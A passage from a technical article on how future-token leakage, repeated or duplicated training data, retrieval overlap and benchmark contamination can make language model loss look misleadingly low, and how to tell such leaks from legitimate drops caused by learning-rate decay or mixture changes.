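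The opposite error is to shift twice. Some training libraries shift the targets internally, so a programmer who has already shifted them ends up with $x_{t+2}$ as the target. The model then has to predict the token after next without knowing the next one. If the text has the same statistics throughout, this cannot be easier on average than the normal task, because extra context never raises the entropy:

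$$H(x_{t+2} \mid x_1,\dots,x_t) \;\ge\; H(x_{t+2} \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t+1})$$

The loss is too high, and the model skips words when it generates text. People tend to investigate a disappointing loss, so they are more likely to catch this error than one that makes the loss look good.

### Convolutions, block averages and normalisation

Some models include short convolutions, which replace each position's representation with a weighted sum of its neighbours. A causal convolution over $k$ tokens looks only backwards:

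$$y_t = \sum_{j=0}^{k-1} w_j\,u_{t-j}$$

A convolution of width $k$ needs $k-1$ zeros of padding to keep its output as long as its input. If the software puts all the zeros at the start, the convolution is causal. If it splits them between the two ends, as is usual for images, the window is centred, and with $k=3$ the output at position $t$ includes $u_{t+1}$, the whole representation of the next token. The loss should then fall towards zero, much as it does when attention has no causal mask. Each additional layer with this bug lets information travel one position further.

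The leak is smaller if the convolution acts only on part of the attention computation. *Optimizing Mixture of Block Attention* (2025) describes a causal convolution over three or five tokens that changes only the keys. Attention compares the keys with a position's query to compute weights, then uses those weights to average separate vectors, the values. If someone centred this convolution by mistake, the next token would change how much weight a position gives to itself or its neighbour, but not the values being averaged. Each attention head would leak one or two numbers instead of a full vector.

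Mixture of Block Attention itself has to guard against another leak. Lu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *MoBA*, introduced the method at the Chinese developer Moonshot AI to make attention cheaper on long texts. It divides the text into blocks of $B$ tokens, and each position attends only to the few blocks that best match its query $q$. The score of block $i$ uses the average of the block's keys:

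$$s_i = q \cdot \frac{1}{B}\sum_{j \,\in\, \text{block } i} k_j$$

For the block that contains the query, this average includes tokens after the query. Lu and colleagues therefore set the score to minus infinity for every block that ends after the query's position. They then select the query's own block regardless of its score and apply a causal mask inside it.

Without these rules, the query's own block would have to compete for selection on its average, so its selection would depend partly on later tokens. The result would reveal at most one bit per attention head. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads would have a capacity of 1,024 bits per token, but very little of it would be usable. In a block of 512 tokens, the next token makes up only 1/512 of the average and would rarely change the result. The signal would be clearest just before the end of a block, where the next token is the only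 later token in the average. The loss would probably be slightly lower, if it changed at all.

A different bug in the same method could leak far more. Lu and colleagues' code applies a causal mask to the query's own block but not to the other selected blocks, which is safe because those lie entirely in the past. If an indexing error put the query's own block among the unmasked ones, the model could attend directly to later tokens in that block. *Accelerating Mixture of Block Attention via Dynamic Routing* (2026) redesigns how the method selects blocks, but it still chooses only among "causally available" ones and uses the averaged keys only for that choice.

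Averages need more care when the model uses them as content. *PoNet* (2021) replaces attention with pooling, which takes averages and maxima over parts of the text or all of it. To make such a model causal, the paper suggests restricting local pooling to a window of earlier tokens and replacing full averages with running ones:

$$m_{T+1} = \frac{T\,m_T + x_{T+1}}{T+1}$$

The average at each position then contains only the text so far, and each new token takes the same small amount of work.

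Normalisation can also leak information. It subtracts a mean and divides by a standard deviation to keep the numbers in a convenient range. Transformers usually normalise each token's vector by itself, which reveals nothing about other tokens. If the software instead normalised each feature across the sequence, every position would receive statistics computed partly from later tokens.

By the same compression argument as for expert choice, the leak can save no more bits than it takes to store the statistics. With 2,048 features, 2,048 tokens and 16-bit numbers, that is 32 bits per token for each layer, so this limit does not rule out a total leak. The actual leak would probably be much smaller, since each token contributes so little to the mean. But the mean could reveal that a rare name occurs somewhere in the text, which would let the model predict the name's first appearance better than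 it should. Running statistics would prevent this leak too.

### Statistics shared across a batch

Batch normalisation computes its means and standard deviations across the examples in a batch. It caused a well-known leak in image models, which He, Fan and colleagues (2019) traced and fixed in *Momentum Contrast for Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning*. Their contrastive learning method, MoCo, takes two random crops of each image. One network turns the first crop into a query vector, and another turns the second into a key vector. Given a query, the task is to pick the key that came from the same image out of many keys from other images. MoCo doesn't predict a next token, but its training task also has a right answer that can leak.

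He and colleagues split each batch of 256 images among eight processors, and each processor normalised its own 32 images. An image's query and key were on the same processor, so the statistics of the same 32 images affected both. The wrong keys came from earlier batches, which had different statistics. The networks could therefore find the right key by matching these statistics, which He and colleagues call a "signature", without learning what the images showed. Picking one key out of 65,536 takes only 16 bits of information.

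Accuracy on the matching task quickly passed 99.9%, while a simple classifier became worse at telling from the vectors what was in the images. He and colleagues then shuffled the images before dividing them among the processors for the keys, but not for the queries, and restored the order afterwards. Of the 31 images that share a processor with a given query, about four will also share one with its key by chance, so the two sets of statistics are almost unrelated. The shuffle removed the problem, which is strong evidence for a leak because the images and the size of the groups did not change. Five years later, Wang and colleagues applied the same idea to expert choice with their shuffled pools.

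*Rethinking "Batch" in BatchNorm* (2021) lists other remedies from contrastive learning: normalising each example by itself, computing the statistics over all processors together, and using moving averages from earlier batches for one of the two networks. Computing the statistics over all processors should work best when the wrong answers come from the same batch as the right one, because all the candidates then have the same signature.

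A language model with batch normalisation would have the same weakness, but the leak would be easier to catch than most. In evaluation, batch normalisation usually switches to averages stored during training, so later tokens no longer affect the statistics. Held-out loss would then be visibly higher than training loss.

### Patch boundaries that depend on later bytes

Byte-level models read the raw bytes of a text instead of tokens. Many of them group the bytes into patches so that the main network has fewer steps to process. Where a patch ends can reveal what comes next. *Bolmo* (Minixhofer, Murray et al., 2025) gives the example of a tokenizer that puts a boundary after "Wor" in "Hello Wor!" but not in "Hello World!". A boundary after "Wor" therefore reveals that the word is not "World".

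Pagnoni, Pasunuru and colleagues (2024), in *Byte Latent Transformer*, state a rule that excludes this, which they call incremental patching. For a patching function $f$ and every position $i$,

$$f(x_{<i}) = f(x)_{<i}$$

The boundaries in the first part of a text must be the same whether or not the rest is there. Byte-pair encoding, the most common way of cutting text into tokens, breaks this rule. Pagnoni and colleagues' model follows it by starting a new patch where a small language model, which reads only earlier bytes, cannot easily predict the next byte. In *You Can Learn Tokenization End-to-End with Reinforcement Learning*, Dauncey and Wattenhofer (2026) train a model to choose its own boundaries. Their model also follows the rule, since each choice depends only on the bytes and boundaries so far.

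Ordinary token-based models also use byte-pair encoding, but this leaks nothing because their loss accounts for the token boundaries. A model that predicts "Wor" rather than "World" has also predicted where the token ends, and the loss on that token covers both the text and the boundary. The leak occurs when a byte-level model gets the boundaries as input without having to predict them.

Gigant, Peng and Quesnelle (2026), in *Decoupling the Benefits of Subword Tokenization for Language Model Training*, trained byte-level models of 1.7 billion parameters with token boundaries marked in the input. They marked the first byte of each token for one model and the last byte for another. Both kinds of mark lowered the validation loss, but the end marks lowered it more. They then repeated the training but removed the marks for validation. The model trained with start marks still did better than a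 plain byte-level model, but the one trained with end marks no longer did, which showed that its lower loss had depended on having the marks.

The tokens averaged 4.75 bytes, so about 21% of bytes ended a token. A yes-or-no mark with that frequency carries at most 0.74 bits. That is much less than the 15 bits that identify a token, but a byte is also much easier to predict than a token. Greene's figure for Qwen3-14B on recent news was only 0.60 bits per byte. The actual leak is smaller than the maximum because much of the information in the marks is predictable from earlier bytes, but even a leak of 0.1 bits per byte would be a sixth of Greene's figure.

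Start marks can reveal a little future information, although Gigant and colleagues treat them as free of it. Byte-pair encoding merges pairs of symbols in a fixed order of priority. Suppose a toy tokenizer merges "e" and "r" first, then "h" and "e". It cuts "then" into t-he-n and "there" into t-h-er-e. A start mark on the first "e" in "there" therefore reveals that "r" comes next. Moving each end mark one byte to the right only turns it into a start mark, so the same small leak would remain.

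Minixhofer and colleagues trained a small network to reproduce a tokenizer's boundaries. It could read only one byte past each possible boundary, yet it was right more than 99% of the time. This accuracy suggests that the text beyond that byte can add at most about 0.08 bits per byte.

Minixhofer and colleagues were converting token-based models into byte-level ones, so they wanted boundaries that depend on the next byte, as the original tokenizer's do. They avoided the leak by making the model predict the boundaries too. Its output vocabulary has 512 entries instead of 256, with two versions of every byte, one followed by a boundary and one not. The loss then includes the error in predicting each boundary, as it does in a token-based model.

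Minixhofer and colleagues also decided not to train the boundary network together with the rest of the model. A boundary is one bit, but the usual way of training the two together would pass the 16-bit score behind it to later layers. Identifying the next byte takes only eight bits, so the score could reveal it completely. They instead trained the network to imitate the tokenizer, because this training does not reward the network for encoding the next byte in its score.

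The contents of a patch can leak even more information than its boundaries. If the model combines all the bytes of a patch into one vector and feeds that vector back to each byte, the first byte receives information about the last. *Dynamic Multi-Byte Prediction With Hierarchical Language Models* (2026) prevents this by putting a start marker before the patch vectors, which shifts them all one place later, so each byte receives information only from earlier patches.

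### An encoder that reads the whole text

*The Free Transformer* (Fleuret, 2025) deliberately gives a language model a capped amount of information about later tokens, so that the model can make some decisions before it writes. For example, a model trained on film reviews might first decide at random whether to write a positive or a negative review, rather than settling this word by word.

The model receives a random 16-bit value at each position, halfway through its layers. When it generates text, these values are pure chance. In training they have to fit the text, so an extra component, the encoder, reads the entire sequence and chooses them. Without a limit, the encoder could simply pass on the answers. Fleuret measures how much it passes on at position $t$ by the divergence $D_t$ between the encoder's distribution over values and the uniform one that the model uses in generation. The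 training objective is

$$\text{cross-entropy} + \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\max(0,\,D_t-\kappa)$$

The loss penalizes the encoder only for information it passes on above $\kappa$ at each position. *Deep Latent-Variable Models for Text Generation* (2022) describes this older technique, known as "free bits", as a reserved quota.

In a small test, Fleuret used strings of 64 underscores with one letter repeated eight times at a random place and occasional exclamation marks as noise. With a quota of 1/64 of a bit per token, the model behaved like an ordinary one. At 1/8 of a bit, the random values encoded where the letters would go, and at one bit they also encoded the noise. At eight bits they encoded the entire string, and the model could no longer generate correct strings when the values were drawn at random.

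The same thing happened when Fleuret trained models of 1.5 and 8 billion parameters on real text. With a quota of four bits per token, the cross-entropy and the scores on standard benchmarks both collapsed. The standard 8-billion-parameter model had a loss of 1.8 nats, or 2.6 bits, so four bits are enough, on average, to pass on the whole next token, but two are not. Fleuret suggests this may be why a two-bit quota did not cause a collapse.

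This cannot be the full explanation, because two bits per token could still have removed most of the loss. The cross-entropy differed by only about 0.01 nats across the quotas that did not collapse, which ranged from a quarter of a bit to two bits. The largest of these quotas allowed 1.2 nats more information than the smallest, but the model used almost none of the extra to predict tokens. Perhaps a code that reveals part of the next token is harder to learn than one that reveals all of it.

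Even without a collapse, the cross-entropy is not comparable with an ordinary model's loss. A fair comparison would add the average of $D_t$, the information the encoder supplied, because the sum is an upper limit on the model's true loss. With a quota of half a bit, the reported cross-entropy could be up to 0.35 nats too low.

A small quota did seem to improve the models. After training on a trillion tokens, the 8-billion-parameter model with a half-bit quota solved 29.9% of the problems in the programming test HumanEval+, compared with 26.8% for the standard model. Leaked information cannot explain this gain, because the model has to use random values when it writes its answers. The model also scored higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, with 62.3% compared with 59.2%, but this gain is harder to interpret because the encoder also runs on existing text, such as a prompt.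 If the encoder read the answer options while the model was scoring them, information about each option could have affected that option's score.

### Wide and narrow channels

A channel is wide if the model can easily get the whole next token through it. Missing masks, missing shifts and centred convolutions all create wide channels. The loss falls, usually early in training, to a level that no language model reaches without a leak, and the model generates useless text. These bugs waste time, but the signs are obvious enough that they rarely mislead anyone for long.

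A narrow channel gives the model only a hint about the next token, so the result looks like a modest improvement. Suppose a leak lowers the loss by 0.05 bits (about 0.035 nats) per token. By Besiroglu and colleagues' version of the scaling formula, a one-billion-parameter model would have to be about a third larger to get the same reduction. A gain of that size would be respectable for a new architecture. The loss may not drop suddenly either, because the model has to learn to use the hint. Kim and colleagues warn that a leak can also improve scores on benchmarks that depend on the probabilities a model gives to existing text, so these benchmarks are not an independent check.

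A leak that fully reveals the next token can lower the average loss only slightly if it affects few positions. Suppose an error at the edges of blocks reveals the next token at one position in 64. If the loss is normally 2.25 nats per token and falls to zero at those positions, the average falls by 0.035 nats, the same as if a small leak lowered the loss by 0.035 nats at every position. The two leaks look identical on a training curve, but a plot of the loss at each position would show the block-edge error as a dip to zero every 64 tokens.

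## Repeated and overlapping data that lower the loss

Data leakage can lower the loss even when none of the model's predictions depend on later tokens, so checks for future token leakage will not find it.

### Repeated passes through the corpus

Howard and Whitaker (2023), in *Can LLMs learn from a single example?*, describe the clearest sign of repetition, which they came across while fine-tuning a language model (training it further on a small dataset). They made three passes, or epochs, over a set of multiple-choice science questions. The training loss dropped suddenly from 0.8 to 0.5 after the first epoch and from 0.5 to under 0.2 after the second, but barely changed during the second and third epochs. In their experience such steps had always come from bugs, so they suspected the training library until another developer got the same curve with custom code.

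The model's memory of earlier batches explains the shape of the loss curve well. Every batch in the first epoch is new, but from the start of the second epoch the model sees data it has already trained on, so the loss drops by an amount that depends on how much it remembers. If the software keeps the same order, every batch returns after exactly one epoch, and the curve stays roughly flat until the next epoch boundary. If the software reshuffles the data, the examples at the start of the second epoch were last seen half an epoch earlier on average, and those at the end one and a half epochs earlier. If the model gradually forgets, its loss should then drop sharply at the boundary and rise slowly afterward.

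Howard and Whitaker tested the explanation by varying the learning rate, which controls the size of each update. They kept the batches in the same order for two epochs. In each epoch, they raised the learning rate over the first tenth of the batches and then lowered it. In the second epoch, the loss dropped sharply towards the end of the first tenth and rose near the end of the epoch. The model had therefore best memorized the batches it first saw at a high learning rate. Most bugs would not produce a loss curve that follows the learning rate of the previous epoch.

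Whitaker also ran a control for the companion report, Weights & Biases' *Can LLMs Learn from a Single Example?*, comparing three passes over 5,000 examples with one pass over 15,000. Only the repeated data produced steps in the loss curve. In a related test with a high learning rate, held-out loss got worse almost as soon as the data began to repeat. With a lower rate, it did not get much worse until the third epoch.

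A loss curve without steps can still come from repeated data. A steadily falling learning rate can smooth the steps out, and some models don't show them at all. Marin, a project that develops language models in the open, saw an "epoch cliff" when it fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Olmo 2 7B but not when it fine-tuned its own model of similar size. The team suspected that their model's pretraining had ended at too high a learning rate.

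Epoch steps may also be smaller in pretraining, where an epoch can last for billions of tokens and the model has more time to forget. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) evaluates a trained model on its own training data in the original order. The model did better on text from some points in training than from others, so the size of an epoch step should depend on when the model first saw the text as well as how often.

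Held-out loss should not drop suddenly at the epoch boundary, since the model has not seen that text. It may keep falling for a while, because the model still learns from a second pass. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* compared repeated data with fresh data directly and estimated that a token in the second epoch is worth 0.87 to 1.02 fresh tokens.

With more passes over the same data, training loss and held-out loss eventually move in opposite directions. In *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026) trained on 10 to 100 million tokens of web text. Held-out loss was lowest after roughly 9 to 14 epochs and then rose, while training loss kept falling. Held-out loss started rising sooner in *Benefit and Cost of Random-Token Replacement under Repeated Data* (2026), which used only 7.4 million tokens of Korean web text. The held-out loss of a 134-million-parameter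 model reached its minimum of 4.97 nats after about five epochs and had risen to 7.80 after 32. In another small-data run, reported in *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), held-out loss was lowest at epoch 16 of 100.

The rise in held-out loss is concentrated in unpredictable tokens. *Entropy-Guided Token Dropout* (2025) describes up to 180 passes over mathematical text, in which the loss on predictable tokens quickly fell to near zero and stayed there, while performance on unpredictable tokens got worse. Training loss should fall most on the unpredictable tokens, because memorisation can barely lower the loss on a token that the model already predicts with 99% confidence. Names and numbers that become easy to predict in the training text but harder in fresh text are therefore a good sign of memorisation.

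If only part of the corpus repeats, the loss curve may show no epoch boundary. In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) used repeated documents for 10% of the training tokens and scattered the copies at random through the run. Held-out loss was highest at an intermediate number of repeats, where it was 1.0% to 4.2% higher than in a run without repetition. For a model with 344 million parameters, the worst case was about 155 repeats, which resulted in the same loss as a run without repetition that used only 67% of the compute. Repeating a smaller set more often did less damage, perhaps because memorising it takes up less of the model's capacity.

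The training curve could make such a run look like an improvement. If the normal loss were about 2.9 nats and the model completely memorised the repeated tenth of its data, the average training loss would fall by up to 0.29 nats, even though the model had become worse at predicting new text.

### Near-duplicates in one context or in successive batches

Developers often join several short documents to fill one training context. If two of them are near-copies, such as web pages built from the same template, the model can attend to the matching passage in the first and copy what came after it. The loss on the second copy then falls to almost nothing after the first few tokens. If one context in ten has a copied passage that fills an eighth of it, and the normal loss is 2.25 nats, this could lower the average loss by up to 0.028 nats.

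Copying from context is a real skill that the model will also use after training. But it makes the loss depend on which documents share a context. Sorting the corpus by website could lower the loss without making the model any better on unfamiliar text, and held-out loss would fall too if the same software prepared the held-out text. One remedy is document masking, which stops attention from crossing document boundaries, though the model can still copy text repeated within a single document. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* lists document masking among the changes the company adopted for SmolLM3, a three-billion-parameter model.

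When copies of the same text appear in successive batches, training on the first can lower the loss on the second. The effect should be stronger than when a copy returns a full epoch later, because the model has had less time to forget the text. Copies in different contexts of the same batch cannot lower each other's loss this way, because the software computes the loss for the whole batch before it updates the weights.

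*What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* includes an extreme version of this. Some runs trained on one portion of the corpus several times in a row before moving to the next. Their held-out loss was up to 0.46 bits per byte higher than in runs with the same token and repeat counts but more widely spaced repeats. That difference is about three-quarters of Greene's total for Qwen3-14B on recent news. The paper doesn't report the matching training losses, but they should be unusually low during each replay and jump when a new portion begins.

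### Faulty shuffling

Shuffling is supposed to keep related texts apart. Marin's retrospective on its 32-billion-parameter model describes a shuffle that did this poorly. Near step 190,000, the training loss moved to a new level and stayed there, but held-out loss did not change. Marin had not changed the data mixture, so it suspected the order of the data.

The software calculated which item to read at step $x$ from

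$$p(x) = (ax+b) \bmod N$$

where $N$ is the number of items and $a$ has no common factor with $N$. This rule reads every item exactly once and needs no stored list, but it can preserve much of the original order. With $a=3$ and $N=1{,}000$, the software reads items 0, 3, 6 and so on, and crosses the whole dataset in about 333 steps. If the files begin with computer code and end with fiction, each sweep will too.

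Marin restarted from step 160,000 with a Feistel shuffle, which splits the binary digits of each index into two halves and mixes them over several rounds. The shift did not return, but Marin had also replaced some of the mathematics data, so the shuffle may not be the only reason. The old mathematics data probably did not cause the shift, though, because the shift came almost 30,000 steps after training began on the mixture that contained it.

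Hugging Face found a similar fault at the start of the SmolLM3 run. A new data loader read long documents from beginning to end, so one poor-quality code file could fill a whole batch. This made the loss noisy and created a risk of spikes. Hugging Face fixed the fault by shuffling the individual sequences in advance, with a different order for each epoch.

Marin first took its shift for a spike, which implies that the loss rose, and Hugging Face saw noise, so neither account documents a false improvement. The same faults could lower the loss if the related texts were easy to predict. Most of that drop would come from the change in the data mixture, and only the part that came from memorizing specific wording in recent batches would count as leakage.

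### Retrieval databases that contain the answer

Some language models look up passages in a database as they predict. DeepMind's RETRO (2022) splits text into chunks of 64 tokens and, for each chunk, finds similar ones in a database of up to two trillion tokens. It then uses those chunks and the text that followed them when predicting the next chunk. If the database contains another copy of the document being predicted, the text after the matching chunk is the same text the model has to predict.

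To limit this risk, RETRO's training excluded retrieved passages that contained the chunk to be predicted. The RETRO paper also reported evaluation loss separately for text with different degrees of overlap with the training data. On text with little overlap, RETRO still had lower loss than a model without retrieval, which the paper presented as evidence that RETRO did more than copy.

A later reanalysis, *On the Generalization Ability of Retrieval-Enhanced Transformers* (Norlund, Doostmohammadi et al., 2023), attributed most of the gain from retrieval to tokens shared by the database and the test text. It found that even limited overlap could lower the loss considerably. Removing whole duplicate documents is therefore not enough, because a shared quotation or standard legal clause can reveal the next few words.

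Whether retrieving an exact match from the database counts as leakage depends on how people will use the model. Retrieval is meant to find such matches when people ask about documents in the database, but they make the loss misleadingly low as a measure of how well the model handles new text. The drop in loss should be largest where a retrieved passage continues with the same words as the text, and absent from the first chunk, which has no earlier chunk to search with.

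### Copies of a benchmark and the irreducible error

Benchmarks, the public test sets that developers use to compare models, can get into training data in several ways. In *Language model developers should report train-test overlap*, Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) mention that developers may scrape a copy of a benchmark from the web, train on the public material used to build it, or store the questions that people send to a model while testing it. Only nine of the 30 developers they examined had published enough for outsiders to judge the overlap between training and test data.

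In *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) deliberately contaminated training data by adding between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set to filtered web text. The test set has 5,000 competition problems with worked solutions, about 1.4 million tokens in total. They trained models of 34 to 344 million parameters on 20 tokens per parameter and measured each model's loss on the reference solutions, given the problems.

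To judge how much the copies helped, they compared the losses with the irreducible error in a scaling law. Chudnovsky and colleagues' formula for clean web text is a convenient example:

$$L(C) = 2.365 + 6.647\times10^5\,C^{-0.317}$$

Here $C$ is the number of arithmetic operations in training. For the 344-million-parameter model, $C$ is about $1.4\times10^{19}$ and the second term is about 0.56 nats. Ten times as much computation reduces that term to 0.27, and another factor of ten reduces it to 0.13. The predicted loss approaches but never reaches 2.365, the irreducible error, which is equivalent to $E$ in Hoffmann and colleagues' formula.

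Schaeffer and colleagues fitted a curve of the same form for each number of copies. The irreducible error on MATH was 3.594 nats without contamination and 0.0347 with 316 copies. Almost all of the models got below 3.594 with a single copy, so by the fitted law, one copy lowered their loss further than unlimited computation on clean data would have.

That result is less dramatic than it sounds. The floor of 3.594 is extrapolated from five small models, and it estimates how well a model could predict the MATH solutions after endless training on web text, not the entropy of the solutions themselves. Part of the floor therefore comes from the mismatch between web text and competition mathematics. A loss of 3.594 nats corresponds to a perplexity of about 36, so a model could predict the solutions much better without memorising anything.

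Schaeffer and colleagues also report that losses with up to ten copies stayed close to those of the clean models. Both statements can be true only if the clean models were already so near their estimated floor that a small improvement would cross it.

A single copy could have produced this improvement by teaching the model the style of the solutions rather than the solutions themselves. Fine-tuning on the MATH training set, which has different problems, also lowered the test loss of models with fewer than ten copies in their pretraining data. A useful control would be to add an equal amount of text from other MATH problems to the pretraining data. If that also lowered the test loss below the floor of 3.594, crossing the floor would not show that the model had memorised the test set.

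With hundreds of copies, memorisation is hard to doubt, because learning the style could not bring the loss close to zero. The most contaminated models scored near-perfectly on the original problems. But when Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the problems or changed the numbers, even the most contaminated 344-million-parameter model solved at most 0.04%, like the clean one. This test is of little use for the single copy, because models trained on so few copies solved hardly any of the original problems either.

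The effect also depended on what else happened to the model:

- Extra training on fresh text diluted the contamination. It lowered the MATH loss of models with few copies but raised that of models with many.
- Fine-tuning on the MATH training set raised the test loss of models with more than ten copies, perhaps because they forgot the memorised solutions.
- Choosing tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, rather than always taking the most likely one, cut the score with 1,000 copies by a factor of 40. One wrong token can take the model off the memorised path.

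Contamination on this scale can be invisible in the training curve. For the largest model, one copy of the test set makes up about 0.02% of the training tokens. Even if the loss on those tokens fell from 3.6 nats to zero, the average loss would fall by less than 0.001 nats. With 316 copies, the share is about 6% and the average could fall by roughly 0.2 nats, but gradually, because the copies are spread throughout training. A few copies are more likely to show up first as an unexpectedly low loss on one benchmark, while the loss on other held-out text looks normal.

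A normal or poor result does not rule out contamination, which can even make a result worse. Marin found that its 32-billion-parameter model had trained on test questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, in a format that lacked the standard test's calculation tags. The model assigned the tags very low probability, and it scored about 22 points below the weakest comparison model.

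### Duplicates in meaning

Contamination filters usually look for shared runs of words, so they miss translations and paraphrases. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) searched the training data of the open model Olmo 3 for texts similar in meaning to benchmark problems and used a language model to judge the closest matches. It found semantic duplicates, texts with equivalent content in different words, for 78% of the problems in the programming benchmark CodeForces. The data for a later stage of training also contained exact copies of about half the puzzles in another benchmark, ZebraLogic.

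They then fine-tuned the model on duplicates of half of a benchmark's problems. On some benchmarks, semantic duplicates raised accuracy by about 20%, as much as exact ones. Accuracy rose equally on the other half, so the model had mainly learned to handle that type of problem rather than the answers to particular problems.

How much a paraphrase lowers the loss seems to depend on the model. Let $g(x)$ be the gradient of the loss on text $x$, the direction in which a small change to the weights raises the loss fastest. After one plain gradient step on $x$ with learning rate $\eta$, the loss on another text $x'$ changes by approximately

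$$\Delta \ell(x') \approx -\eta\, g(x)\cdot g(x')$$

For an exact copy, the dot product is the squared length of $g(x)$. If a paraphrase's gradient is as long as $g(x)$, the cosine similarity between the two gradients is the fraction of an exact copy's benefit that the paraphrase provides.

*Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (Kazdan, Levi et al., 2026) compared the gradients of 1,000 texts with those of altered versions, including translations into Chinese, French and German. In weak models, the gradients of a text and its translation were often no more alike than those of two unrelated English texts. In stronger models, they were consistently more alike. The same corpus may therefore contain more effective repetition for a large model than for the small one developers used to test the corpus.

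Large corpora also have more of these near-matches. Kazdan and colleagues compared 192 million documents from a deduplicated web corpus. As the sample grew past about ten million documents, the closest matches became more similar than the trend in smaller samples predicted. To see the effect on training, they trained models on documents drawn repeatedly from limited pools. Small models trained almost normally, but larger ones had increasingly high held-out losses. The repeats were exact copies, which they describe as a worst case, so the experiment does not show how much real paraphrases would raise held-out loss.

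None of these experiments measured how much semantic duplicates lower the loss on the text they duplicate. A paraphrase has the same content as the original but different wording, so the drop should be modest and mostly on names, numbers and answers. Some of the drop is legitimate, because learning a fact from one article and using it to predict another is ordinary learning, and future texts will repeat the same facts. The drop reflects leakage when the test is supposed to use problems that are new to the model.

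### Signatures of data leakage

The entries for repeated passes, replayed portions and benchmark copies are based mainly on the experiments above. Most of the other entries, and most of the token patterns, are inferred from the mechanism and need testing.

| Cause | Training loss | Loss on fresh held-out text | When it appears | Tokens most affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated passes | Steps down, then keeps falling | No step; may keep falling, then rises | At epoch boundaries | Hard-to-predict tokens in the repeated text |
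| Small part of the corpus repeated many times | Falls gradually | Slightly higher | Throughout, as copies return | Tokens in the repeated documents |
| Near-duplicates in one context | Lower | Lower only if its contexts also contain copies | Early, once the model learns to copy | Second copy, after its first few tokens |
| Portions replayed in successive batches | Low during replays, higher when a new portion starts | Higher | At each change of portion | All but the easiest tokens in the replayed text |
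| Faulty shuffling | Shifts up or down, or becomes noisy | Little immediate change | When the order reaches a new run of related text | Tokens typical of that text |
| Retrieval of the scored text | Lower if training texts have copies in the database | Unchanged if no copies or shared passages exist | As the model learns to use retrieval | Continuations of matching passages |
| Exact benchmark copies | Often no visible change | Unchanged on other text; much lower on the benchmark with many copies | When the model is tested on the benchmark | Wording and answers in the copied format |
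| Semantic duplicates | Small, gradual fall | Little change on unrelated text | More in stronger models | Names, numbers and answers |

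## Sudden drops that are not leaks

A sudden drop in training loss, or a gap between training and held-out loss, can also appear when nothing has leaked. Developers cause many sharp drops on purpose, so an investigator should first compare the loss curve with the log of changes to the run.

### Planned changes

Lowering the learning rate can cause a large drop in loss. In a warmup-stable-decay schedule, the learning rate rises briefly, stays constant for most of the run and then falls, often to zero. *Training Dynamics of the Cooldown Stage in Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rate Scheduler* (Dremov, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) reports that the validation perplexity of a 210-million-parameter model trained this way dropped sharply over the last 20% of training. With different shapes for the final decay, the perplexity curve closely followed the learning-rate curve, a pattern that a leak would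 not obviously produce.

At a high learning rate, each update overshoots a little, so the weights jitter around a good solution. Averaging the weights over recent steps cancels much of this jitter. When Marin trained its eight-billion-parameter model at a high learning rate, the averaged weights had a held-out loss about 0.015 bits per byte lower than the current weights. This gap shrinks as the learning rate falls. If learning rate decay explains a drop, the loss should therefore fall more for the current weights than for the averaged weights.

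Held-out loss on fixed text should fall at the same time. Marin saw this on a set of English web pages when it lengthened its decay phases from 1,000 to 2,000 steps, but the loss rose on some other held-out sets, including posts from Reddit and Twitter. Marin traced the rise to texts that ended in a space, unlike its training data. The longer decay had made the model assign those final spaces a lower probability.

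A fall in held-out loss makes memorised training text an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't rule out leakage of future tokens. To test whether the learning rate decay caused the drop, the developer can resume training from a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) made just before the decay, using the same data and the old learning rate. If the decay was the cause, the drop should disappear.

A change in the data mixture lowers the training loss at once if the new mixture is easier to predict. Suppose a model has a loss of 2.5 nats on web pages and 1.0 on computer code. If the share of code rises from 10% to 30%, the average loss falls from 2.35 to 2.05, although the model has not changed. Logging the loss separately for each source would show that the losses on web pages and code stayed the same.

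Held-out loss is a less reliable guide to a mixture change than to a learning-rate change, because it should fall only if the held-out text resembles the added text. In Marin's experience, when training loss shifts but held-out loss stays stable, the mixture has normally changed. Held-out loss can also rise, as Marin's loss on the English web pages did considerably when it moved to a higher-quality mixture, even while it was lowering the learning rate. Marin suspected that a difference in formatting was the cause but did not investigate. In short trial runs, adding high-quality text lowered the loss on similar held-out text without improving the model's performance on tasks.

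Developers often change the data mixture and the learning rate together, so it is hard to tell which caused a drop. *MiniLingua* (2025), which describes a small model for European languages, attributes a sharp drop near the end of training to a larger share of high-quality data. But the learning rate fell to zero over the same last tenth of the run, which could explain much of the drop by itself. Four short runs from one checkpoint would separate the two causes by testing the old and new mixtures, each with a constant and a falling learning rate.

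Longer context can also lower the loss, because the model has more text to base each prediction on. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Entropy of Context Length Scaling in LLMs*, used well-trained models to estimate the lowest achievable loss with a context of $l$ tokens, and found that it roughly follows

$$L(l) \approx C_0 + \frac{C}{l^{\gamma}}$$

where $C_0$, $C$ and $\gamma$ are constants that depend on the text. Each doubling of the context therefore removes the same fraction of the remaining gap to $C_0$.

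Comparing the loss at different positions in the sequence can help distinguish a drop caused by longer sequences from a leak. If a run moves from 2,048 to 4,096 tokens per sequence, the first 2,048 positions have no more context than before, so their average loss should hardly change, and nearly all of the drop should come from the second half. A leak would usually lower the loss in the first half too.

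A longer context may lower loss less on held-out text than on training text. In *Information-Theoretic Analysis of Next-Token Prediction under Markovian Data* (2026), longer contexts lowered both training and test loss on a corpus of simple stories, but the gap between the two widened. A wider gap after a context change is therefore weak evidence of data leakage. When Shi and colleagues trained small models on 200 to 750 million tokens, validation loss started to rise once the context was too long for the amount of data.

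### Abrupt learning

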